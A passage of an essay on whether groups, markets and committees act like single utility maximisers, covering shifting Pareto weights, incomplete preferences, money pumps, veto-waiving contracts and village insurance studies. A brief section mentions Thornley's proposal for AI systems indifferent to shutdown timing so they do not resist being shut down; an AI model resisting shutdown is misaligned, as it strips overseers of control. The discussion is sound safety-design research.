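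Suppose Eva and Finn disagree about the colour as before. If the agent always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Eva and a green one to Finn, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. No agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities can match it. If one person has more than two thirds of the weight, that person always gets the whole cake. If both have more than a third, the agent always splits it. If one person has exactly two thirds, the agent can choose either, but somebody still expects less than 27.

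Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto efficient, judged by each person's own beliefs, exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that the agent always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

Here Pᵢ(observations) is the probability of all the agent's observations under person i's original beliefs, given the agent's actions. Eᵢ[Uᵢ] is person i's expected utility from the action under their updated beliefs. If the two people have the same beliefs, the probabilities are always equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) later published a version of the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

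If Eva and Finn start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Eva gets the whole cake because her weight is above two thirds. If each had been only 60% sure of the colour, the weights would have become 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent would have split the cake. Both would have preferred this, because a 60% chance of a whole cake worth 30 has an expected value of 18, which is less than the value of half the cake.

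The proof uses an imaginary coin toss to decide whether Eva's beliefs and utility function apply or Finn's do. The starting weights are the chances of each result. An efficient policy is the best policy for a single agent who doesn't know how the coin landed and learns about it by Bayes' rule. In this sense the group has a single utility function and a single set of beliefs. But the coin doesn't exist, and the agent's 90% confidence that it landed on Eva's side isn't a belief about the cake. Adding the coin to the description of the outcomes makes a single utility function possible, as a similar addition does in Wentworth's example of travelling to New York or Boston.

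The two approaches lead to opposite choices about the cake. If a group averaged Eva's and Finn's beliefs and added up their utilities, it would value the split at 40 and the colour-based policy at 30, so it would reject the policy that both of them want. Averaging seems better suited to a regulator deciding whether a bet does any good. Shifting weights describe a market better, because traders can bet on their disagreements without approval from anyone who holds the average belief.

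Critch and Russell assume that people know one another's beliefs and still disagree. But Finn might reasonably treat Eva's confidence as evidence that the cake is red. By similar reasoning, economists' no-trade theorems imply that fully rational traders would accept the market's price as at least as well informed as their own opinions, and so would have no reason to bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that people trade anyway, perhaps unwisely. In one online prediction contest, the simple average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. Shifting weights would let such people bet because they are overconfident in their own beliefs.

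Critch and Russell acknowledge that the policy also depends on people's willingness to honour the agreement after it has settled their implicit bets. If the cake turns out to be red, Finn gets nothing, although he likes cake as much as Eva does, so he would gain by breaking the agreement. A betting market can avoid this problem by collecting the stakes in advance.

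## Systems that cannot be exploited yet have no utility function

The sections so far were about whether a group behaves like a single maximiser. *Why Subagents?* starts instead with a system that nobody can exploit, whether or not it has members, and argues that a committee of utility maximisers would make the same choices even when no single maximiser would.

### A committee that must agree

A system whose strict preferences form a cycle will pay to swap its way back to where it started, as in the money pump described earlier. So if nobody can exploit a system, its strict preferences contain no cycles. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) traces this argument to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes.

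A system can avoid being exploited without ranking every pair of options. In the post's example, a system prefers a pizza with one topping, pepperoni or mushroom, to a plain one, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to either of those. It has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, and keeps whichever it has. Every swap it accepts adds a topping, so no series of swaps can return it to its original pizza with less money.

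Suppose the system also refuses to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza with a free drink, although it likes free drinks. Then no utility function describes it. As with the anchovy pizza in the first section, the unranked toppings can't have equal utility, because the system would then accept the swap to get the free drink. Philosophers often use small improvements like this drink to argue that some options can't be compared. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incomplete preferences, and conclude that the tests need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

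One can still number the pizzas so that the system never swaps a higher-numbered pizza for a lower-numbered one, for example with plain at 0, mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and both at 3. The post calls this a weak utility function. But putting pepperoni at 1 and mushroom at 2 works equally well, and either numbering suggests a preference between the two that the system doesn't have.

A committee describes the system better. Suppose it has two members, who give the pizzas these utilities:

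| | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee makes a swap only if it lowers neither member's utility. Both members accept any swap that adds a topping, but one of them always vetoes a swap between pepperoni and mushroom.

One can build such a committee for any finite set of options, as long as the system's preferences contain no cycles. The committee has one member for every ranking that places each option above everything the system likes less. If the system does not rank A and B against each other, at least one member places A above B, and at least one places B above A. The members all place B above A exactly when the system prefers B to A. A small change to the method handles options that the system ranks as equal.

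The smallest number of members that works is called the order dimension of the preferences. It is 1 for a complete ranking and 2 for the pizzas. With ten toppings, if the system preferred one pizza to another only when the first had all the toppings of the second and more, ten members would be enough for all 1,024 possible pizzas.

Other preferences need many more members relative to the number of options. For example, a system choosing among ten beers and ten wines might prefer each wine to every beer except one, with a different exception for each wine, and have no other preferences. Each exception requires a member who ranks that beer above its wine. Doing this for two beers would make a member's ranking circular, so the committee needs ten members for only twenty drinks. With infinitely many options, a committee may need infinitely many members.

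### From path dependence to missing preferences

Preferences that depend on history appear to contain cycles. An observer who ignored where the traveller in the earlier example came from would see them prefer New York to Boston and also Boston to New York. Once each combination of a city and a starting point counts as a separate outcome, the cycle splits into two preferences that don't meet:

- "New York, from DC" over "Boston, from DC"
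- "Boston, from Philadelphia" over "New York, from Philadelphia"

The traveller can't swap "New York, from DC" for "New York, from Philadelphia", because nobody can change where they came from. These outcomes are therefore unranked, and the traveller's preferences, which looked cyclical, are only incomplete. A committee can represent them as easily as it represents the pizza preferences. In a market, the traders are the committee, and the distribution of wealth is the history they can't undo.

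The result covers swaps, but not choices between things the system doesn't already have. If a system with no pizza is offered either pepperoni or mushroom, the committee's rule doesn't determine which it takes. Wentworth accepted this in an online discussion, and said that the choice depends on internal details that the preferences leave out.

The argument's biggest omission is uncertainty, because every option in it is a known outcome. The post conjectures that a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers could represent any inexploitable system when outcomes are uncertain, but calls this a wide-open problem.

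### Sets of utility functions

Robert Aumann solved part of this problem in 1962, when he removed completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He showed that there is still a utility function that gives a higher expected value to one lottery than another whenever the system prefers the first, although a higher expected value no longer implies a preference. This is like the weak utility function for pizzas, but for lotteries.

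In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok replaced the single function with a set. If a system's preferences satisfy the remaining axioms, with a suitable version of continuity, then there is a set of utility functions such that

the system ranks A at least as high as B exactly when E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in the set

Each function acts like a committee member with a veto. With the utilities in the table above, a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom gives each member an expected utility of ½. The committee prefers this toss to a plain pizza, but doesn't rank it against getting pepperoni for certain. It is indifferent between this toss and one between a pizza with both toppings and a plain pizza, which also gives each member ½.

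A committee theorem for known probabilities therefore predates *Why Subagents?* by fifteen years. But the theorem assumes independence and continuity, and doesn't show that a system without them would be exploitable.

The conjecture faces another difficulty when the system's beliefs may also be incomplete. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops completeness from a version of Savage's framework in which acts can lead to lotteries. The preferences then correspond to a convex set of expected utilities that may be state-dependent, meaning that the same prize can have different utilities in different events. At least one member of the set must be an ordinary pair of a probability function and a utility function, but the others need not be. Their beliefs may therefore not be separable from their tastes, the same difficulty observers face with asset prices. The conjecture requires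 every member to be an ordinary pair, and Nau needs a stronger axiom to guarantee this.

Uncertainty also makes it less clear what a system with missing preferences should do. Suppose a system has no preference between a pepperoni pizza and a mushroom pizza, even if one of them comes with a free drink. A coin toss determines which pizza is in each of two closed boxes, and box 1 comes with a drink. The system has box 2. Under a principle called stochastic dominance, it must prefer box 1, which offers the same chance of each pizza plus a drink. Under another, called statewise maximality, it may keep box 2, because it wouldn't prefer box 1 however the coin landed.

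*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues for stochastic dominance in such cases. A committee of expected utility maximisers would also choose box 1, because both members gain a drink and neither loses any chance of their favourite topping. But the committee knows that if the boxes were open, the member whose favourite topping was in box 2 would veto the swap. This doesn't make the committee exploitable, but it means that the rule "keep what you have unless you prefer the alternative" leads to different choices before and after the committee learns something.

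Sets of utility functions are also harder to study than single ones. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes separate measures of how incomplete a decision maker's beliefs and tastes are, and uses a simple investment problem to show how incompleteness affects behaviour. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) studies how to test whether observed choices fit an incomplete preference when the researcher can't choose which options people face. It finds that dropping completeness makes the test computationally hard.

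### Whether the committee members exist

*Why Subagents?* proposes that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee, and offers its argument as a theoretical basis for the idea that a mind contains many parts with competing wants. Wentworth would bet that calculating a person's preferences from a full map of their brain would reveal several optimisers, not one.

The theorem provides little evidence for this, because it supplies a committee for any preferences without cycles. The locked safe from the first section never trades, and neither would a committee of two members with exactly opposite rankings. The theorem therefore represents the safe as two utility maximisers who disagree about everything, even though the safe contains no agents.

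The members can also have preferences that the system lacks. Any committee for the traveller must include one member who would rather have reached New York from DC than from Philadelphia, and another with the opposite preference. The traveller may not care which city they came from, since it only affects whether they would now prefer to be in Boston.

Behaviour also doesn't determine who the members are. Suppose both members of the pizza committee like both toppings, and each gives 2 to their favourite topping, 1 to the other, and 3 to the two together. They would accept and veto the same swaps between pizzas as the pepperoni lover and the mushroom lover. The two committees respond differently to some lotteries, though. Suppose each has a pepperoni pizza and is offered, in exchange, a 70% chance of a pizza with both toppings and a 30% chance of a plain one. The pepperoni lover refuses, because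 0.7 is less than 1. The members who like both toppings accept, because each expects 2.1 instead of 2 or 1. But even lotteries can't reveal how many members there are. Adding a third member whose utility is the sum of the other two's would never change the committee's decisions, because this member accepts anything the others both accept.

When a reader raised a similar worry, Wentworth replied that behaving like a committee differs from being built as one, but that evolution might connect the two. If an organism's parts form a committee, a mutation that changes one part's preferences still leaves the organism without cyclic preferences. In most other designs, he argued, a small change would create cycles and waste resources. He therefore conjectured that committee-like behaviour rarely evolves unless the organism is built somewhat like a committee. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it concerns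 how evolution searches among designs, so the theorem neither supports nor undermines it. We can identify a market's members by finding the traders, but evidence that a brain or a bacterium has members would have to come from examining its internal structure.

### The money pump for completeness

Gustafsson (2022), however, argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that incomplete preferences are irrational. Gustafsson claims to find compelling money pumps against anyone who violates completeness, transitivity or independence, but only something close to a money pump against those who violate continuity.

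Ruth Chang suggested the pump for completeness in 1997. Suppose the pizza system has a pepperoni pizza with a free drink and knows it will get two offers. The first is to swap the pizza and drink for a mushroom pizza, and the second is to swap the mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza without a drink. The system has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both. It would then have a pepperoni pizza again, but no drink.

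The committee in *Why Subagents?* avoids this loss because it refuses both swaps. But refusing swaps can also make it miss a certain gain. Suppose the committee has a pepperoni pizza without a drink, and can swap it for a mushroom pizza and then swap that for a pepperoni pizza with a drink. It refuses the first swap, so it never gets the drink. This problem later led Wentworth to doubt his original conclusion.

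In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that neither problem is a reason to expect complete preferences. Chang's pump works only if the system accepts both swaps, and its preferences never require it to. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the pepperoni pizza with a drink, it would refuse the pepperoni pizza without a drink and keep the mushroom pizza.

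Thornley argues that this policy never makes a system act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such a system would give up an option X only if it could later get something no worse than X. Suppose it prefers P to Q. The policy could force it to choose Q over P only by excluding P for being worse than X. But then Q would also be worse than X, by transitivity, so the policy would exclude Q too.

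He later extended the policy to cover gains. The system should reject a series of trades if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. It can choose at random among the rest. In the example where the drink comes at the end, keeping the original pizza is worse than ending up with the same pizza and a drink. The system therefore makes the first swap, after which it may keep the mushroom pizza or go on to get the drink.

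Thornley also claims more broadly that no theorem shows that a system must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing something worse than it could have had. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker offers bets that together guarantee a loss, constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses. Under it, a way of responding to evidence is undominated (no alternative does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some) exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so they can't be used against a system whose preferences have gaps.

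One critic responded that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a small theorem of their own. Suppose a system has a price it would pay to move from any world to any other. If nobody can pump money out of it, and it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. It also assumes completeness, since the system has a price for every move. By the end, the two agreed on most of the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or just left an assumption unstated.

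Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds if the goal is only to model how an AI system behaves. He thinks Thornley's goal is instead to establish how the system actually decides.

Thornley has a practical reason to defend incomplete preferences, because he wants to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Roughly, he proposes that an AI have no preference between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times, so that it wouldn't spend resources to prevent or cause a shutdown. This design would fail if competent systems had to have complete preferences.

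### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen developed a formal version of this defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls a system invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss, whether or not its preferences force it to, and never misses a sure gain.

The system follows a rule based on one that Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The system first discards any plan that it ranks strictly below another available plan. Then it discards any plan that it finds exactly as good as one it has already discarded. Petersen adds that the system must not choose a remaining plan that was worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage. It may choose freely among the rest.

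Petersen proves that this rule makes a system invulnerable, even under uncertainty, if:

- no cycle of its "at least as good as" rankings includes a strict preference
- its preferences stay the same as it moves from one decision to the next
- it faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and knows the tree's structure
- it has a single set of probabilities, so that only its tastes are incomplete
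- it evaluates a plan by what the plan would do in each event, weighted by the event's probability

The system must also plan in one of several ways. It can reconsider all its plans at every step, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards. Or it can work backwards from the last decision, predicting what it would do at each point, in which case this restriction isn't needed. Working backwards with Bradley's rule alone isn't enough, because the system could still miss a sure gain.

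A traditional objection to money pumps is that people can avoid them through resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it even when they would now prefer to do something else. Gustafsson argues against this idea in a chapter of his book. Petersen's rule is less demanding, because it only breaks ties and never requires a system to choose something it likes less. But it makes current choices depend on options that are no longer available, which someone could still call irrational. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle about a scuba holiday and a safari to argue independently that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a rational series of choices.

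Wentworth made the more practical objection that real systems rarely know which trades they will be offered. He thought the defence relied on small decision trees that hide this problem. Thornley replied that a system can treat a possible offer as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance that someone will later offer a drink, then swapping pepperoni for mushroom now gives the system a chance of up to 50% of getting a pepperoni pizza with a drink. Petersen noted that his results hold for finite trees of any size. If an offer comes as a complete surprise, a system may regret its earlier choice, but so may a system with complete preferences. These replies seem right about whether incomplete preferences are irrational, but they leave open how well a real system could do the planning.

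### Whether the gaps survive

A system that remembers what it turned down might gradually fill the gaps in its preferences. If it gives up a pepperoni pizza with a drink for a mushroom pizza, it will then refuse to trade the mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza without a drink, as though it preferred mushroom. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

He and Eric Chen answer it with a mule that is hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. This doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it was equally free to choose the water at the start.

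Wentworth wasn't convinced. He thinks a system that picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences has merely filled all its preference gaps at once. For some purposes, including shutdown, he cares about what a system does rather than what it could have chosen.

Repeated choices can distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. Suppose a system sometimes chooses a mushroom pizza alone over a pepperoni pizza with a drink, and sometimes the reverse. If it finds them equally good, it should always choose a mushroom pizza with a drink over a pepperoni pizza with a drink, whereas a system with a gap in its preferences might choose either. No single utility function over pizzas predicts this pattern, but an observer who saw only one series of choices could always find a function that fitted it.

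Petersen also considers systems that discover new choices over time. If the new choices involve only outcomes that were already available, the system remains as free to choose among those outcomes as before. If they involve new outcomes, some gaps in its preferences can close. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as pizzas, books and concerts, and the system can rank any two options within a group but no two from different groups. Petersen proves that, however many offers arrive, the system will still be able to choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups.

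This limit doesn't apply to the original pizza system. The proof assumes that if the system can compare A with B and B with C, it can also compare A with C. But the pizza system can compare either pepperoni or mushroom with a pizza that has both toppings, and can't compare pepperoni with mushroom. Markets violate the assumption in the same way, because two allocations can be unranked even though everyone would prefer a third to either.

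## Whether traders would contract their way to one utility function

A market can leave two allocations unranked because one trader prefers the first and another prefers the second. Soares doubts that capable traders would leave matters there. In his dialogue with Wentworth, an outsider makes two offers to Alice and Bob, the traders in peppers and mushrooms:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | loses 1 pepper | gains 2 mushrooms |
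| Second offer | gains 3 peppers | loses 2 mushrooms |
| Both offers together | gains 2 peppers | no change |

Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, so they miss two peppers they could have had without giving anything up. Wentworth takes this missed guaranteed gain as evidence that a market isn't an agent. Soares replies that people who want peppers would accept both offers, and that Alice would then give Bob one of her two extra peppers.

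If Alice and Bob can pay each other, they can do even better. At the dialogue's market price of 3 peppers per mushroom, the first offer brings in mushrooms worth 6 peppers in exchange for 1 pepper, so Bob could give Alice a mushroom and both would gain. The second offer brings in 3 peppers in exchange for mushrooms worth 6. They should therefore accept the first offer and refuse the second. The market in *Why Subagents?* would already do this, because its traders can divide an offer among themselves.

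Agreements made in advance matter more when traders can't pay each other afterwards. Suppose Alice and Bob know that one of two equally likely offers is coming. Either Alice would gain $1,000,000 and Bob would lose $1, or the reverse. Once the offer arrives, whoever would lose $1 has a reason to veto it. But if they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

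Wentworth objects that utility has no natural unit, so Alice and Bob can't just do whatever raises their total utility. Soares agrees that their utility functions alone don't determine which deal to choose, and says Alice and Bob also need some shared idea of a fair deal. One possible rule is to give each person a utility halfway between those of their best and worst possible deals, which selects the same deal whatever units they use.

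### A contract to waive vetoes

Soares's argument changed Wentworth's mind about what incomplete preferences imply. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell turn the argument into a contract between two people who share a pizza:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

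When someone offers John and David a different pizza, they swap only if both prefer it. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. In the post's terms, such preferences are strongly incomplete, meaning the pair prefers one option to another but doesn't rank some third option against either.

John and David can sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto over swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his over swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they will start with either mushroom or anchovy and then get a single offer, of anchovy if they have mushroom and of pepperoni if they have anchovy:

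| Chance of starting with anchovy | Contract | Final pizza | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | None | 1/2 mushroom, 1/2 anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | Both waive their vetoes | 1/2 anchovy, 1/2 pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3/4 | None | 1/4 mushroom, 3/4 anchovy | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3/4 | Both waive their vetoes | 1/4 anchovy, 3/4 pepperoni | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | John waives his, and David waives his with probability 1/3 | 3/4 anchovy, 1/4 pepperoni | 2.75 | 1.5 |

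If the two starting pizzas are equally likely, the contract raises each person's expected utility by 0.5. If anchovy has a probability of 3/4, David will usually have to give way, and the same contract lowers his expected utility by 0.25.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When John and David sign, they make a random draw that gives David a 1/3 chance of losing his veto. Anchovy stays as likely as it was without a contract. The only change is that a 1/4 chance of mushroom becomes a 1/4 chance of pepperoni, which both prefer, so each gains 0.25.

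### Why only complete preferences would last

The same method works for any strongly incomplete preferences over a finite set of options, if every relevant swap has some chance of arising. The pair ends up with anchovy more often as John becomes more likely to waive his veto, and less often as David becomes more likely to waive his. If anchovy becomes rarer when both always waive, they can lower David's probability of waiving until anchovy is exactly as common as before. If it becomes more common, they can lower John's instead.

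The post also argues that a utility function describes any preferences that are not strongly incomplete. Suppose the pair prefers X to Y and doesn't rank X against Z. It must rank Z against Y, because otherwise Z would be unranked against both X and Y, making the preferences strongly incomplete. It can't prefer Y to Z, since it would then also prefer X to Z. So it prefers Z to Y, just as it prefers X to Y. Options that are unranked against each other therefore compare the same way with everything else, and a utility function can give them the same number.

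Together, these two results imply that a pair of traders without a joint utility function always has another contract worth signing, so their preferences are stable only if they fit a utility function.

If David loses his veto in the pizza example's draw, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni stay unranked, but both now rank above mushroom and below sausage, so they can be given the same utility. This is looser than ordinary indifference, because the pair won't swap either one for the other. It is also fragile. If pepperoni with a free drink became available and David still preferred anchovy, anchovy would be unranked against both plain pepperoni and the better option with the drink. John and David would then have a reason to sign another contract.

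### What the contract takes for granted

Many contracts can benefit both people. When the starting pizzas are equally likely, John could always waive his veto while David waives his with probability 1/2. David would then gain 0.75 and John nothing. Reversing the probabilities gives the 0.75 to John, and deals between these extremes help both. *Why Not Subagents?* treats the choice among these deals as a bargaining problem and acknowledges that the argument fails if bargaining breaks down. Even if the two reach a deal, their joint utility function depends on their preferences, who bargained better, and how the random draw came out.

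Bargaining is harder when people don't know each other's tastes, because John can exaggerate how much he dislikes anchovy. One reader of the post cited the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. According to this theorem, a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them generally can't guarantee that they will make every trade that would benefit both.

Differing expectations can also stop John and David from signing a contract. Suppose David is 75% sure that they will start with anchovy, and John is 75% sure that they will start with mushroom. Each expects to be the one who gives way, so each expects to lose 0.25 from the simple contract, in which both waive their vetoes. Randomising doesn't help, because David will sign only if his chance of waiving is at most two thirds of John's, and John will sign only if David's chance is at least one and a half times John's. If their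 opinions were swapped, each would expect to gain 1.25 from the simple contract.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the argument work when beliefs differ. But bets shift influence towards whoever predicts better, as in Critch and Russell's result. The group would then follow a policy that both members wanted in advance, yet that policy would not maximise any fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

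The post also makes the odd assumption that John and David think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell defend this for cases in which a designer or evolution shapes a system's preferences before it starts trading. People who looked ahead while trading would sometimes accept a worse pizza to exchange it later. For example, if many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is worth more to John and David than it would be for its taste alone. Its value falls as time runs out, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. Their contract would then have to specify what to do at different times and in different circumstances, so no fixed ranking of toppings would describe their behaviour.

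Someone must also enforce the contract. If the pair starts with mushroom and is then offered anchovy, John would rather reclaim his veto, because keeping his promise will lower his utility from 2 to 1. Finn would likewise rather break the agreement about the cake once he sees that the cake is red.

Finally, contracts take time and money. If signing one lowered each person's utility by 0.3 units, John and David would sign when the two starting pizzas were equally likely, but not when anchovy had a probability of 3/4. A large market has far more goods and traders, so it has many more gaps to negotiate over, and some may be too small to justify a contract.

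### Whether the gaps need filling

Thornley objected that the argument works only against a shortsighted veto, which is one of many ways to handle incomplete preferences. His own rule, described in the previous section, takes future offers into account, so a system that can foresee its offers can follow it and doesn't need a contract. If a system can't foresee them, it won't know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a farsighted designer might still want to complete the preferences of a shortsighted system.

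Even a designer can't always help in this way. Suppose a system must choose between a pepperoni pizza and a mushroom pizza. In half of all cases, choosing mushroom leads to a later offer of pepperoni with a free drink. In the other half, choosing pepperoni leads to a later offer of mushroom with a free drink. If the system can't tell these cases apart, half the time it will end up with a pizza that it could have had with a drink, whichever pizza the designer makes it prefer. If the first kind of case instead occurs 60% of the time, making the system prefer mushroom reduces these failures to 40%, but a system that could foresee the later offers would avoid them entirely.

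In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen distinguished a group whose members negotiate from a single system with gaps in its preferences. Wentworth thought a single system would commit itself to whatever its imaginary committee would agree on, though he said he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that the system itself, not just the negotiating members, would strictly prefer to following his rule.

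The pizza example helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose a single system has both David's and John's utility functions, and the two starting pizzas are equally likely. It has four plans:

| Plan | Expected utility by David's function | Expected utility by John's function |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy for mushroom | 3 | 1 |
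| Accept only pepperoni for anchovy | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If the system applies Petersen's rule to whole plans at the outset, it discards the first plan, because the second is better by both functions. It may then follow any of the other three. The system can accept both swaps while its preferences remain incomplete, and no commitment would be better than that by both functions. But if it accepts both, it behaves exactly as John and David would under their contract, and behaviour is what matters to Wentworth.

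Petersen's distinction is a good reason not to apply the contract argument to every system with incomplete preferences. It doesn't give us the same reason to exempt markets, because a market has members. John and David each have a reason to sign the contract, whether or not it makes sense to say that the pair prefers anything.

### Markets of weak agents

Wentworth accepts the argument for markets of very intelligent traders but is still unsure whether it extends to less capable ones. In the dialogue, he says that no argument will persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to make side deals in ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Soares concedes that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding exploitation.

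A system that begins as a market of weak agents might also become more intelligent without its members becoming any smarter, so the members might never learn to make the deals that Soares describes. Wentworth is also not convinced that people should want to complete their own preferences this way. If human values resemble a market of simple parts, he isn't sure that making the parts better negotiators would be the right way to improve those values.

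Because financial markets contain capable traders, Wentworth and Lorell challenge the view of most economists that real markets have no representative agent. If that view is right, there should be unsigned contracts that would benefit everyone, and someone could get rich by arranging them for a share of the gains. Wentworth expects such contracts to look like insurance. He and Lorell think most of the work would be designing and marketing contracts whose benefits ordinary people could see.

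### How far people insure one another

Economists would call these unsigned contracts missing markets, and the post's alternative title is *Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences*. When markets are complete, people can trade claims on which offers outsiders will make. John could then buy a claim that paid him whenever he had to accept anchovy.

Such claims would remove the path dependence in the earlier share-trading example. Traders A and B began with equal wealth, but one series of an outsider's quotes left A with about 51.5% of their combined wealth. If they had agreed beforehand to insure each other so that they always ended up with equal wealth, A would have given B two shares of each company after that series. The price of a Google share would then have been one Apple share, as it was after the other series, and the Pareto weights in Negishi's sum would never have changed. The weights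 would still matter, because this kind of insurance fixes them at whatever they were when people signed, and it doesn't include traders who arrive later.

Townsend (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, tested how close real people come to full insurance. If people share risk efficiently, and have the same information and patience, each person's consumption depends only on the group's total. For any two people,

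λ₁u₁′(c₁) = λ₂u₂′(c₂)

where λ is a person's Pareto weight and u′(c) is their marginal utility of consumption. Suppose two farmers have equal weights and logarithmic utility. If one harvests 12 sacks of grain and the other 4, they each eat 8. They still eat 8 each if their harvests are reversed the following year. As Townsend puts it, the village should behave as though everyone pooled their crops and then divided them optimally.

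Townsend used data on 40 households in each of three villages in southern India from 1975 to 1984. Farming there was very risky, and households' incomes didn't rise and fall together much, so neighbours had plenty of scope to help one another. Gifts, loans and sales of bullocks could in principle have the same effect as formal contracts, and by looking at consumption Townsend could test all these arrangements at once.

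Household consumption rose and fell with the village average. Once Townsend accounted for that average, a household's own income, illness or unemployment had little further effect. A statistical test rejected full insurance, though Townsend considers it a surprisingly good benchmark, and in one village people without land were less well insured than their neighbours. Insurance was incomplete even though these villages were a favourable setting for the contract argument. Many families had lived there for generations, residents could know a good deal about one another's work and harvests, and the villages had their own ways of enforcing agreements.

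Differences in taste complicate tests like this. Someone who doesn't mind risk should bear more of the village's shared risk, and a researcher might mistake the resulting swings in their consumption for poor insurance. In *Intertemporal Risk Pooling in Village Economies*, Fafchamps and Shrinivas (2024) developed a test that allows for different attitudes to risk and delay. They found that these attitudes differed widely between households in Indian villages, but ignoring the differences barely changed the test's results.

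Economists have three standard explanations for incomplete insurance: people may break their promises, hide their income, or work less hard once they are insured. In each case, a household's consumption would follow its own income to some extent, so observing this pattern doesn't show which of the contract's premises has failed.

Attempts to sell insurance provide a more direct answer to Wentworth and Lorell's challenge. In *Barriers to Household Risk Management*, Cole, Giné and colleagues ran randomised experiments in rural India with a policy that paid out according to rainfall. Lower prices increased demand, but Cole and colleagues concluded that most households wouldn't buy the policy even if it paid out as large a share of premiums as US insurance does. Their evidence suggests that people didn't trust the product, were short of cash when they had to pay, or gave it little attention.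 An unsigned contract can therefore be valuable without making anyone rich, because winning customers' trust may cost a seller more than the contract would earn.

New insurance can also replace help that people already receive. 3ie (2019), an organisation that evaluates development programmes, published an eight-year study of rainfall insurance in the Indian state of Gujarat. Payouts often replaced informal transfers, and the insurance had no measurable effect on consumption or savings. An entrepreneur who sees only the formal market could easily overestimate how much risk people have left uninsured.

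### Markets designed to maximise one thing

A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* asked whether the argument could run in reverse, so that someone given a utility function could design a market that maximises it. Machine learning researchers Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) did something close to this in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*. They built "societies" of simple agents that together solve problems usually given to a single learner, which takes a series of actions and tries to collect as much total reward as possible.

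Each agent in the society can perform one kind of action. At every step, the agents bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, acts, and collects any reward, and then receives the winning bid from the next step. Its profit is

reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now)

where γ discounts later rewards. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it has no reason to bid more or less than the right to act is worth to it. Chang and colleagues prove that the agents are in equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing its own bids, if each bids the total reward that the society can expect after its action. The best action then always wins, so the society follows the best possible policy.

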